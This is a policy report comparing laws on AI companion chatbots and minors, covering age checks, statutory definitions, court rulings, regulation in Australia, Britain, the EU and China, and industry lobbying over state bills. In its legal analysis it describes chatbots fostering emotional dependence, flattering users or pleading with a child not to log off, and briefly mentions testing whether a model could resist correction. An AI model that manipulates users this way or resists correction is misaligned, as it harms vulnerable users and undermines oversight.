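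Nobody checks what the account holder enters, so the signal still depends on an unverified declaration, usually made by a parent. By contrast, a Texas law on app stores calls for a "commercially reasonable method of verification", according to Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*. Parents have less reason than children to lie about a child's age, but they share devices. The California State Assembly cites a survey in which 60% of parents said their child under 12 used a smartphone, most often the parent's own. If a girl opens a chatbot on her mother's phone, the app will receive a signal that she is an adult. The system has not started, so there is no error rate for it yet.

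Adam's Law relies on this signal or, failing that, on the age determination required by California's law on addictive feeds. A company can avoid checking ages if it gives every user the protections meant for children, according to the text at GovBuddy. The makers of general-purpose assistants are unlikely to choose that, because adults would also be limited to one-hour sessions until the company actually knew they were adults.

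### What a company has to know

Many other states require no age check. Their rules for minors apply only when a company has enough evidence of a user's age, and each law's wording determines how much is enough. "Actual knowledge" usually means that the company knows the user is a minor, for example because he entered his true birth date. A "should have known" standard would also cover a company that ignored obvious clues.

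Hawaii's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026) uses a standard somewhere between the two. Its rules for minors apply if a company has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty that a user is a minor". The act does not define reasonable certainty, so it is unclear whether the standard would be met if OpenAI's software calculated an 80% chance that a user was under 18.

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2311* (2026) put similar words in its definition of a minor. A person counted as a minor only if the company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that they were under 18. A 14-year-old whose age the company did not know would not have counted. The governor vetoed the bill on June 19, 2026. According to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2311*, she objected to its limits on lawsuits and damages, not to this definition.

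Arizona's bill also protected only an "account holder". Hawaii's negotiators replaced that term with "user", according to a conference report from the Hawaii State Legislature (2026). But the change made little difference, because the final act defines a user as a person who "has or generates an account or profile". Read literally, even Hawaii's rule on referring suicidal users to a crisis service covers only people with accounts.

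The table applies three laws to a 14-year-old boy. The column for California's SB 243 refers to that law's special rules for minors, which Adam's Law replaces.

| What the company can see | SB 243, California ("knows") | Hawaii's act | Adam's Law, California |
|---|---|---|---|
| He gave his true age | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| He registered as 19 but mentions his ninth-grade teachers | Probably not protected | Depends on "reasonable certainty" | Protected if his phone signals that he is a child |
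| He uses the app without an account | Protected only if the company learns his age | Not protected | Protected if his phone signals that he is a child |
| He uses his mother's phone and her account | Probably not protected | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |

Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reports opposite complaints about this kind of wording. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, called it a "technical loophole" that would excuse companies when a user was probably a child but had never said so. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, argued that Hawaii's version could push companies to verify ages or collect too much data about users' behaviour.

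Jaisimha's objection is stronger where the law does not require companies to check ages. A company that runs age prediction software may learn that a user is a minor, which triggers its legal duties, while a competitor that does not check may avoid them. AB 1043 reduces the incentive not to check by treating a company that receives an age signal as having actual knowledge of the user's age. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a company with "clear and convincing" evidence that the user is a different age must rely on that evidence instead.

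### Five products and three definitions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities, as a system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Adam's Law uses the same definition. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that a chatbot with these capabilities counts whatever its purpose, unless an exemption applies.

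New York's law defines a companion chatbot by its behaviour, such as whether it remembers earlier sessions and raises emotional subjects. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the GUARD Act's definition as based on intent, because it depends on whether a company designed or marketed the product to simulate companionship. Hawaii requires both design and behaviour, so the system must be designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering users, asking emotional questions unprompted and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Arizona's bill covered any "conversational AI service" open to the public, with nine exclusions.

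| Product | SB 243, California | Hawaii's act | Arizona's vetoed bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose assistant with memory | Probably covered | Unclear, depends on its design and whether it asks emotional questions | Covered, unless it is a feature of another app |
| Game character | Covered if it can talk about mental health, sex or subjects outside the game | Covered only if it meets the full definition | Probably excluded as a feature of another app |
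| Homework tutor | Unclear, depends on how sociable it is | Probably not covered | Excluded if it keeps to a narrow topic |
| Talking toy | Covered if it forms a relationship or is likely to stir emotions | Probably covered, but the child may not count as a "user" | Unclear, because of an exclusion for voice assistants |
| Customer service bot | Excluded if used only for that | Probably not covered | Excluded if used only for that |

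A homework chatbot that answers algebra questions and keeps no record of the student is probably outside California's definition of a companion chatbot. If the company gives it a cheerful personality and stores details such as last week's bad grade, it could meet a lonely student's social needs and might then fall within the definition. Adam's Law exempts colleges that provide chatbots only for educational settings but has no similar exemption for high schools.

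In Hawaii, a talking toy that remembers a five-year-old and asks whether she is sad could easily meet the definition. But a parent probably created the account, so unless the toy also has a profile for the girl, the company can argue that she is not a user. California's exemption for voice assistants would not cover a toy that forms a relationship with her.

Exemptions for customer service bots are clear only when the bot does nothing else. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that many products have several purposes and that the bills often do not specify whether a product's main purpose determines if it is exempt. Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warned that SB 243 could reach ordinary website chatbots. Some of the bill's supporters worried instead that it would cover too little, and withdrew their support after legislators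 exempted smart speakers and video games and made other changes, according to an analysis from the California Legislature.

ITIF wants laws to separate companions from general-purpose assistants, because customer service bots and similar tools carry little risk of emotional dependence. It praises a revised federal bill, the CHAT Act 2.0, for creating tiers of chatbots, which would avoid applying rules about romance to a shopping assistant. But Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork, and a definition based on OpenAI's intent might not have covered the product. California's approach fits that case better, but it covers almost any capable chatbot that remembers its users.

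A broad definition matters most when the law bans minors from the product. As introduced, the GUARD Act would have required users to prove their age for any chatbot that gave replies "not fully predetermined by the developer", but it would have banned minors only from a narrower group designed to simulate companionship. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* overstates the ban when it argues that the broader definition would in effect keep minors from all chatbots. Public Knowledge is right, though, that companies unsure which group their chatbots were in would have had a reason to exclude minors from both.

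### The case against age checks

Civil liberties groups object first to the loss of privacy. To identify minors, a company has to check adults' ages too, and adults tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Someone who would tell a chatbot about a drinking problem from an anonymous account may not do so after uploading a driving licence. ITIF adds that adults who cannot verify their age, or who refuse to give up anonymity, would lose access to lawful speech.

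Critics also worry about teenagers who need help. Public Knowledge opposes broad age limits because they would keep young people from using AI in useful and expressive ways, although it accepts age checks for erotic chatbots. ITIF says many teenagers use chatbots to ask privately about sexuality, illness or relationships, and it objects to the CHATBOT Act's provision for collecting logs of children's conversations. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, calls the bill a "one-size-fits-all mandate".

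Parental control is most dangerous for a child whose parent is abusive. Under Adam's Law, parents must be able to cut off access for a child under 16, and only a parent can relax the default settings for any minor. A father could cut off his 15-year-old daughter's access while she is asking a chatbot how to report him. The law makes an exception for notices that would endanger a child, but the exception does not apply to cutting off access.

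In any system that relies on parental controls, parents more often fail to use the controls than misuse them. The California State Assembly reports that fewer than 1% of minors on Discord and Snapchat had a parent using the monitoring tools. If parents use chatbot controls as rarely, the default settings will stay in place for nearly everyone under 18.

Supporters of age assurance make their strongest case on privacy. Common Sense Media backed age assurance in its joint ballot measure with OpenAI. The California State Senate's announcement of Adam's Law described the age signal as "privacy protective", and the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks' *Asm. Wicks' Bill to Protect Kids Online Passes Assembly with Bipartisan Support* (2025) called AB 1043 a "privacy-first approach". The app receives an age bracket but no document. Even the libertarian Reason Foundation's *Examining California's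 Digital Age Assurance Act* described this approach as better than earlier methods, though with room for improvement.

ITIF's own proposal is fairly similar. Parents would turn on a "child flag" when setting up a device, and services with age-restricted material would have to respond to it. The main difference is that AB 1043 asks for every user's age, while ITIF's flag would be optional. The Electronic Frontier Foundation is less willing to compromise. When it opposed a 2026 proposal to extend California's system to browsers and websites, it criticized the whole system as a threat to speech, privacy and security. Legislators later dropped the proposal.

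The privacy critique has influenced the laws. Hawaii's legislature declared that regulation should avoid mandatory collection of identity documents. Some states apply their restrictions to all users to avoid age verification, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

Supporters have a weaker answer to concerns about access and abusive homes. They can reasonably say that a teenager is better off with a safe chatbot than an unsafe one, and that most parents are not abusive. But an age signal that hides a teenager's identity from OpenAI doesn't stop an abusive parent from reading her conversations.

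### How courts have treated age checks

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that makes websites verify users' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that minors have no right to such material, that adults have no right to see it without proving their age, and that the burden on adults was incidental, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. The dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny because the law burdened adults' access to speech that is legal for them.

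The decision probably allows a state to require age checks for an erotic chatbot, and Public Knowledge reads it that way. It is much less clear that a state can require them before a 16-year-old discusses algebra or loneliness with a chatbot, since minors have a right to most such speech.

Lower courts have become more willing to accept age limits on social media. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a law on age verification and parental consent while NetChoice's lawsuit against it continued, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025) notes. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional but that NetChoice had not shown enough harm to block it at that stage. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit let the age estimation rules in California's design code take effect but kept other parts blocked.

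In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio, which requires children under 16 to get parental consent before using social media. Masnick and Gellis, in *netchoice*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt, treat the ruling as a predictable result of *Paxton* and accuse the judges of falling for a moral panic. They are hostile critics, but the ruling suggests that courts will allow age checks for more than pornography.

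A federal judge blocked Virginia's one-hour default limit on social media on February 27, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Virginia's Social Media Time-Limit Law for Minors Blocked* (2026). The two-hour default in Adam's Law is an obvious target for a similar suit, and ITIF expects challenges to time limits on chatbots. California can reply that its law does not repeat Virginia's mistake of exempting news and sports. But its definition of a companion chatbot exempts game characters only if they cannot discuss certain subjects, including mental health and sex. A challenger could argue that this exemption also distinguishes by subject matter and deserves strict scrutiny.

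No court appears to have ruled yet on an age check in a chatbot law. NetChoice has sued Vermont over a law on children online and New York over its restrictions on addictive feeds, which NetChoice says violate the First Amendment (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*).

### Is a child a different kind of user?

Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, has long argued that rules written for internet "users" in general assume those users are adults. In *One in Three* (2015), she, John Carr and Jasmina Byrne estimated that a third of the world's internet users were under 18 and said that those who govern the internet largely overlooked them. Children have rights to protection, but also to information, privacy and a say in decisions that affect them. They become better able to exercise these rights as they mature.

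Her argument supports separate rules for children but not a ban. It also counts against giving parents the same power over a 17-year-old as over a 9-year-old. Adam's Law partly recognizes this by treating 16- and 17-year-olds differently on memory and access. A later review by Livingstone, Mariya Stoilova and Monica Bulger, cited by the California State Assembly, gives another reason not to rely too heavily on parents. It found that the evidence did not show that parental control tools worked.

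The alternative view is that adults share children's vulnerabilities, though usually to a lesser degree. A recently bereaved 50-year-old man may be easier for a chatbot to manipulate than a confident 16-year-old. Public Knowledge therefore wants companies to be held responsible for harm to any user. It objects that the GUARD Act would let companies make unsafe chatbots as long as they kept children out.

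Some rules need to single out children. Parental alerts make sense only for minors, and sexual role-play that is legal between a chatbot and an adult is abusive when the user is 13. Crisis protocols don't need to single out children, because a suicidal adult needs one as much as a suicidal teenager does, and a company can provide one without knowing anyone's age. Limits on flattery are harder to classify, because adults are susceptible to it too but have a stronger claim than children to choose a chatbot that flatters them.

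## Chatbot rules for children outside the United States

American campaigners turned to courts and state legislatures partly because Congress had not passed a children's online safety law. Most other rich countries already had national regulators with some power over online services, and few families there have sued chatbot companies. Australia and the United Kingdom are extending online safety laws written mainly for social media, the European Union relies on a general AI law with additions for children, and China has written new rules for human-like AI.

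Deadlock in the US Congress seems to explain less about the timing of chatbot rules than one might expect. In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) date the first enforceable rules in Australia, California and New York to between August and November 2025. The British government can usually get a bill through Parliament, but in December 2026 it was still consulting on how to cover every chatbot.

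### Australia

Under Australia's Online Safety Act of 2021, industry groups draft codes of practice, and the eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, can register and enforce them. eSafety announced six such codes in *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*, covering app stores, games, pornography sites, generative AI and companion chatbots. They took effect on March 9, 2026, with civil penalties of up to A$54.6 million, according to The Educator's *AI assistants now used by 4 in 5 Australian children*.

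Under the code for AI services, a company must first assess how likely its system is to produce restricted material, such as sexual content, encouragement of self-harm or instructions for violence. If the risk is high, the company must check users' ages and control access. If the risk is medium, it can either check ages or build safeguards against the material. Because these duties depend on what a system can produce, a company can't avoid them by calling a general-purpose assistant a work tool. But a chatbot could make a lonely child dependent on it without producing any restricted material.

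The code also applies to the sites where developers get their models, including Hugging Face, GitHub and Microsoft's cloud marketplace. These sites must hold customers to Australian law, take complaints and report to eSafety. California's SB 243 and New York's companion law have no such rule. The Australian rule could matter most for small companion apps built on freely available models, whose makers may be hard to find or unable to pay damages.

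The regulator can also get information that American families usually need a lawsuit to obtain. On October 16, 2025, it sent legally enforceable questions to the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. It published a summary of their answers five months later, in March 2026, and no settlement could seal those answers. eSafety found that none of the four had meaningful age checks. Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation, and only Character.AI directed users to crisis support when it detected self-harm in their messages. However, the answers were the companies' own descriptions of their products. In November 2026 the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, asked for stronger powers to examine AI systems independently, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*.

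After receiving the questions, Chub AI withdrew from Australia, Chai stopped offering free chats, and Nomi promised better age checks. Character.AI added age checks for Australians. It also removed chat for under-18s, but little of that change can be attributed to Australia because the company was also under pressure from American lawsuits.

The country's ban on social media accounts for under-16s does not cover standalone chatbots, but Fraser and colleagues think it arguably prepared the public for age limits on chatbots. The ban is not an encouraging model of enforcement, since fewer than two in ten children under 16 lost all their accounts, according to a survey described in the Family Online Safety Institute's *What two nationwide conferences are teaching us about online safety* (2026).

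In November 2026 Australia went further on the duty of care than any American legislature has. The lower house amended the Digital Duty of Care Bill to require services to protect children from chatbots designed to simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships, as Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reported. The amendment doesn't ban children from using chatbots. Parliament passed the bill on November 25, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026). If the final text kept the amendment, it fills the main gap in the codes. Critics warned that the bill would chill free speech, which the regulator denied, according to iTnews' *eSafety rejects warning of internet bill chilling free speech*. In the United States, a federal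 judge would probably have considered that objection before the law took effect.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 places duties on search engines and on services where users share material. It therefore covers a chatbot that searches the live internet or lets users share its replies, but not one that only generates replies in private. This distinction has little to do with how dangerous a chatbot is. When the chatbot Grok produced sexualized images of real people without their consent, the regulator Ofcom investigated the social network X, where Grok operates. In early February 2026, Ofcom decided not to investigate the company behind the standalone Grok app, according to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow.

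In March 2026, the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred to extend the existing system, and the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on April 29, gave it the power to do so. On December 8, DCMS, the department now responsible for online safety, opened a consultation on using that power (*Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). The consultation runs until January 26, 2027, and regulations are to follow later that year. Companies would have to assess and reduce the risk that their chatbots produce illegal content, and Ofcom could fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

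The new power would still leave a gap, because it concerns illegal content. Encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain, so the rules would apply to a standalone chatbot that did it. Giving a girl tips for starving herself is generally not a crime, so a standalone chatbot would apparently have no duty to withhold them, even though the Online Safety Act treats such material as harmful to children.

A separate plan, *Growing up in the online world* (2026), deals with children's relationships with chatbots. The UK's science and technology department (DSIT) published it in July after a consultation that drew more than 116,000 responses. Under-18s will lose access to chatbots that mainly offer sexual content, and other chatbots will be barred from offering them sexual role-play. All chatbots except those typically used in business or customer service will have to impose regular breaks on under-18s.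 The government may also ban children from services that give harmful mental health advice if other measures fail.

None of these chatbot rules is in force, and experts have yet to advise on how long or frequent the breaks should be. The government tested restrictions with about 300 teenagers before choosing an overnight curfew for social media, but the plan describes no such trial for chatbot breaks. In *The UK plans to ban romantic AI chatbots for under-18s*, Reinecke, Lyreskog and colleagues welcome the attention to young people but argue that young people have bigger worries about AI than romantic companions. Britain's ban on social media for under-16s is further along, with a deadline of May 26, 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Britain sets deadline for social media restrictions* (2026).

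Brazil's online safety law suggests that the gap in Britain's came from its drafting. The Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent, signed in September 2025 and in force since March 2026, applies to any information technology product or service that children are likely to use. This definition doesn't require users to share material with each other, so the statute appears to cover standalone chatbots, although it has no special rules for companion chatbots.

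### The European Union

In February 2023, long before Megan Garcia sued, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion chatbot Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing the lack of age checks and the risk to children and emotionally fragile people. It later fined the company behind Replika €5 million. Privacy law let the authority act quickly but does not set standards for what a chatbot should say.

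The EU's AI Act comes closer. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, if the aim or effect is to materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban might cover a companion chatbot that pleads with a 13-year-old every night not to log off. A regulator would have to show that the chatbot exploited her age, which is harder if it pleads with adults in the same way. The regulator could act before she was hurt, and without proving that the company meant to harm her. Fraser and colleagues note that, for ordinary companions, the act otherwise requires little more than telling people that they are dealing with a machine.

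The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to protect minors. In July 2025, the European Commission issued guidelines advising platforms not to switch on built-in chatbots automatically for minors or encourage minors to use them. The guidelines are not binding and do not cover chatbots that operate outside a platform.

In November 2025 the European Parliament voted 483 to 92 for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent. The vote did not change the law, because only the Commission can propose EU legislation. The Commission's draft Digital Fairness Act may still restrict simulated relationships. Spain, Greece and Slovenia were already working on their own social media bans in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Eyes Rapid Ban on Social Media for Under 16s* (2026).

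The EU's newest protection addresses misuse rather than dependence. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned apps that create fake nude images of real people, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It targets apps like the one students in Almendralejo used on their classmates. Britain criminalized such tools in the Crime and Policing Act, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026).

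### China

China's rules are the most detailed, and many of them protect adults too. Five government agencies issued them on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the rules cover AI services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they don't provide such interaction. A general-purpose assistant could presumably fall under the rules if people used it as a confidant.

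Companies may not aim to addict users or replace their real social lives. They also may not cater to users so excessively that they cause dependence and damage real relationships. This rule on sycophancy is much broader than the ban on excessive flattery in Adam's Law. When a user asks to leave, the chatbot must end the conversation at once. Article 18 of the measures requires a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, for adults as well as children. If a user shows clear signs of suicide or is suffering a serious financial loss, the company must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

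Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other human-like service. A mode for minors must offer time limits, and parents must be able to block particular characters.

Companies must send a safety assessment to the provincial internet regulator before launching a service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that the assessment exists. Fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but authorities can also order a company to stop offering the service, a much greater threat.

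*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin Yanyan, 2026) compares the Chinese draft with the New York and California laws. It argues that American law lets users decide what relationships they want with AI and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and builds social values into the product. An article in Just Security, an American law and policy site, argued that the United States should follow China in treating emotional dependence as a risk at every age. Adults are now suing OpenAI, and this approach would fit their cases better than most American statutes do.

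The Chinese model also has a drawback that Americans could not easily separate from its benefits. The same article that prohibits encouraging suicide also prohibits content contrary to "socialist core values". Users must register and give their age and an emergency contact, which gives them good reason not to confide secrets. A ban on excessive catering to users is also vague, and an American court might reject it for the same reason the Ninth Circuit rejected California's "materially detrimental" standard. Even in China, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticize the measures' definitions and want the test for who is vulnerable to include users' mental state.

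### The three routes compared

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Place | Rule | Who it protects | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Codes on age-restricted material | Mainly children | In force since March 2026 |
| Australia | Digital duty of care | Everyone, with a clause on children and chatbots added in the lower house | Passed November 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Illegal content duties for standalone chatbots | Everyone | Consultation open |
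| United Kingdom | Sexual content limits and breaks | Under-18s | Announced, regulations to come |
| Brazil | Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent | Children | In force since March 2026 |
| European Union | AI Act ban on exploiting vulnerability due to age | Anyone whose age makes them vulnerable | In force since February 2025 |
| European Union | AI Act ban on nudification apps | Everyone | In force since December 2026 |
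| China | Measures on human-like AI | Everyone, with extra rules for minors and older people | In force since July 2026 |

The rules differ most for a chatbot that acts as a 15-year-old girl's boyfriend, never mentions sex and gradually persuades her to drop her friends. China bans such a service outright. Australia's codes probably don't cover it, though its new duty of care may. Britain would require the chatbot to take breaks. In the EU, a regulator would have to prove that the chatbot exploits the girl's age and is likely to cause significant harm.

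National regulators evidently don't need lawsuits to act, but American cases still influenced them. Fraser and colleagues count the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, which Garcia and the Raines made public by suing, among the events that prompted the new rules.

### Who also watches frontier models

In Britain and Australia, different bodies handle child safety and frontier AI risk. Ofcom can fine a company over illegal content. The UK's AI Security Institute tests the most capable models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks, but it cannot block a release. If the institute found a model dangerously good at hacking, Ofcom's powers over content would be poorly suited to stopping it. December's consultation could bring the two fields slightly closer, because it includes AI tools that act on a user's behalf. Australia's eSafety has no general responsibility for frontier models. The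 Australian government has set up a separate AI safety institute, and iTnews reported in November 2026 that the government was also proposing an AI safety regulator.

The European Commission combines the two tasks more closely. Its AI Office supervises the most capable general-purpose models, and the Commission also enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms. An official who asks a developer how it trained and tested a model could learn about both sycophancy and more dangerous failures. China's national internet regulator leads regulation of companion chatbots and generative AI in general, and it has backed a voluntary framework that discusses loss of control.

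A shared regulator makes it easier to use the same evidence and expertise for both problems, but it doesn't create a binding rule for either. China's mandatory assessments of companion chatbots cover users' ages, hours of use and emergencies, but don't specifically require testing whether the underlying model could help build a weapon or resist correction.

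## Industry-backed bills and the trade over state AI laws

Five Chinese agencies could write one set of chatbot rules for the whole country, but American companies have to deal with Congress and 50 state legislatures. Few lawmakers there want to vote against protecting children, and the cause's popularity also makes it useful to people with other aims.

A company facing regulation can help write a milder rule than it would otherwise get. The company then has a law it can accept, legislators can tell voters they have acted, and a stricter bill seems much less urgent. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a related pattern in laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers gained from them because legal sellers had to close, though the two groups didn't need to cooperate.

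Issue linkage ties a popular measure to an unpopular one so that legislators have to accept or reject them together. A senator who wants a children's safety law but opposes overriding state AI laws may vote for a package that does both, because she doubts she will get another chance to pass the safety law.

Both practices can look like ordinary compromise. Legislators consult companies because engineers know what a product can do, and they trade votes because few bills pass otherwise. Better evidence that a company has shaped a rule for its own benefit would be a draft it wrote, an exemption that suits its products more than the bill's purpose, or opposition from the families whose stories inspired the bill. When legislators link two measures, it matters whether both address the same problem, whether the popular one could pass alone, and who insisted on combining them.

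### California's ballot proposal

In October 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill that Common Sense Media had co-sponsored and OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Californians can also pass laws by popular vote if supporters collect enough signatures. Common Sense prepared a ballot measure on children and AI, and OpenAI prepared a competing one.

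A rival ballot measure is a powerful bargaining tool in California. If voters approve two conflicting measures in the same election, the one with more votes prevails. Voters who can't tell the two apart may also reject both. OpenAI could therefore have defeated Common Sense's proposal without convincing voters that it was a bad idea.

On January 9, 2026, the two organizations replaced their proposals with a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which Common Sense Media says it wrote. It would have required age assurance, parental controls and yearly risk assessments, and banned advertising aimed at children. It would also have barred chatbots from simulating romance with minors or making them emotionally dependent. The table compares the joint proposal with the vetoed bill and with Adam's Law, SB 1119, which Newsom signed that September.

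| | AB 1064 | Joint ballot proposal | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main approach | No companion chatbot for minors if it is foreseeably capable of listed harms | Age assurance, parental controls, limits on manipulation | Risk assessment, default limits, forbidden behaviour |
| Outside audits | In the original version only | Every year | Every two years, the first by 2029 |
| Who could enforce it | Attorney general and harmed children | Attorney general | Public prosecutors, and harmed children for some duties |
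| OpenAI's position | Opposed | Joint backer | Supported |

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was fairly open about the company's motive, telling KQED that Common Sense had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that trust mattered for the "societal license to be able to operate." James Steyer of Common Sense said that competing measures would confuse voters and that he would use whatever route produced a law. He also cited his group's polling showing overwhelming support for stronger protections. If the polling was accurate, Common Sense might have won a vote on its own measure, but it would have had to campaign against a much richer opponent.

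Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, objected to putting the rules into the state constitution, where they would be hard to revise. That is a serious problem for a technology that changes every few months. The legislature can fix a badly drafted chatbot statute the following year, but changing a constitutional amendment generally requires another statewide vote.

OpenAI, which had announced its support for the proposal, also funded a coalition to promote it. Companies often pay for campaigns they support, but a coalition named for parents and children can mislead voters who don't know that an AI company is paying for it.

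In March 2026, child safety and technology policy groups wrote to OpenAI asking it to withdraw the measure. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which signed the letter, said that the protections were too narrow and that the measure would limit families' ability to sue (EPIC, 2026). The groups also objected to OpenAI's role, regardless of the measure's contents. "A company with this record does not get to write the rules," they wrote, citing lawsuits over suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations.

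Supporters had already postponed the ballot effort in February and turned to the legislature. Critics still had reason to want a formal withdrawal, because legislators negotiate differently when a company can threaten to take its own version to the voters. Californians never voted on the proposal. The legislature used parts of it in SB 1119, but made audits less frequent and added a limited right for families to sue.

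Whether OpenAI got a milder rule depends on what would have happened otherwise. SB 1119 is milder than AB 1064, but Newsom had vetoed AB 1064 and might have vetoed it again. Compared with SB 243, the law already in force, SB 1119 adds audits, default limits and a longer list of forbidden behaviour. OpenAI accepted these obligations and in return avoided a rule that might have forced it to stop serving minors. This looks more like a compromise than a trick, though families who wanted a general right to sue had little say in the January agreement.

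### The Oregon law and its copies

Oregon's SB 1546 is an example of how companies ordinarily influence a bill. Senator Lisa Reynolds, a pediatrician and the bill's main author, consulted TechNet, whose members include Google, OpenAI and Meta (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026). TechNet largely supported the bill but worried that it would require more frequent notifications than other states did. Legislators amended it, and the final law requires reminders to minors every three hours, as SB 243 does.

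Oregon's law kept provisions that companies usually dislike. A person can sue for $1,000 per violation, according to JD Supra's *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI*. The rules for minors apply when a company "has reason to believe" that a user is under 18. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, considers this standard broader than those in California and Washington. But Oregon exempts more products than California, including software that operates solely for customer service, education or financial services.

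By March 2026, legislators in six other states had introduced bills that closely resembled Oregon's. Transformer found three changes that favoured companies. Five of the six bills exempted chatbots built into another service. The bills also limited lawsuits, and those that limited them most let only the attorney general enforce the law. They also narrowed the circumstances in which a company had to treat a user as a minor.

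The exemption for embedded chatbots is the most revealing of these changes. If a 14-year-old girl tells a stand-alone companion app that she wants to die, the bill requires the company to have a protocol for responding, but it may not require one if she tells an assistant inside a social network. Transformer noted that Meta and Google could benefit, since both can offer chatbots inside services that people already use. A small company whose only product is a companion app would not.

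An exemption based on where a chatbot appears has little to do with how dangerous the chatbot is. Legislators had a legitimate reason to exclude some embedded chatbots, such as the help window on a shoe shop's website, but Oregon had already excluded those by exempting customer service software.

| State and bill | Exempted embedded chatbots in March 2026 | Google publicly supported it | Outcome |
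|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona HB 2311 | Yes | Yes | Vetoed |
| Colorado HB 1263 | Yes | Not documented | Signed after amendments |
| Georgia SB 540 | No | Not documented | Signed |
| Hawaii SB 3001 | Yes | Yes | Signed after amendments |
| Idaho SB 1297 | Yes | Not documented | Signed |
| Nebraska LB 1185 | Yes | Yes | Stalled, but the state enacted another chatbot bill, LB 525 |

The outcomes are from Gluck and Fryc's tracker. Nebraska's enacted law is the Conversational AI Safety Act, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026).

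### What did Google do?

Google publicly supported three of the bills, and one of its representatives suggested changes to Hawaii's bill at a hearing on March 18. Neither the company nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the exemptions or Google's part in drafting them. In September, NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported that the technology industry had contributed heavily to many state bills, and that some of the laws enacted in 2026 would exempt most of the popular chatbots from the rules they appeared to create.

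Similar wording shows that the drafters had a common source, but not who wrote it. Colorado's bill dates from February 19, before Oregon's legislature had passed SB 1546, so Colorado's drafters must have worked from a bill still under debate or from a circulating draft. A circulating draft would fit the accusation against Google, but legislators and lobbyists of every kind share drafts.

Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that he had not seen any model bill. He said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" and worked with lawmakers on one provision at a time. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project called it a familiar "playbook" in which lobbyists supply the text of a bill and use other groups to create the appearance of local support.

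Google's published proposals offer some support for Bagchi's account. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* calls for a federal law that would require disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient, ban game-like rewards, and require a protocol for questions about self-harm. Several of the state laws contain similar rules. If a company openly asks every legislature for the same provisions, the resulting bills will be similar even if the company wrote none of them in full.

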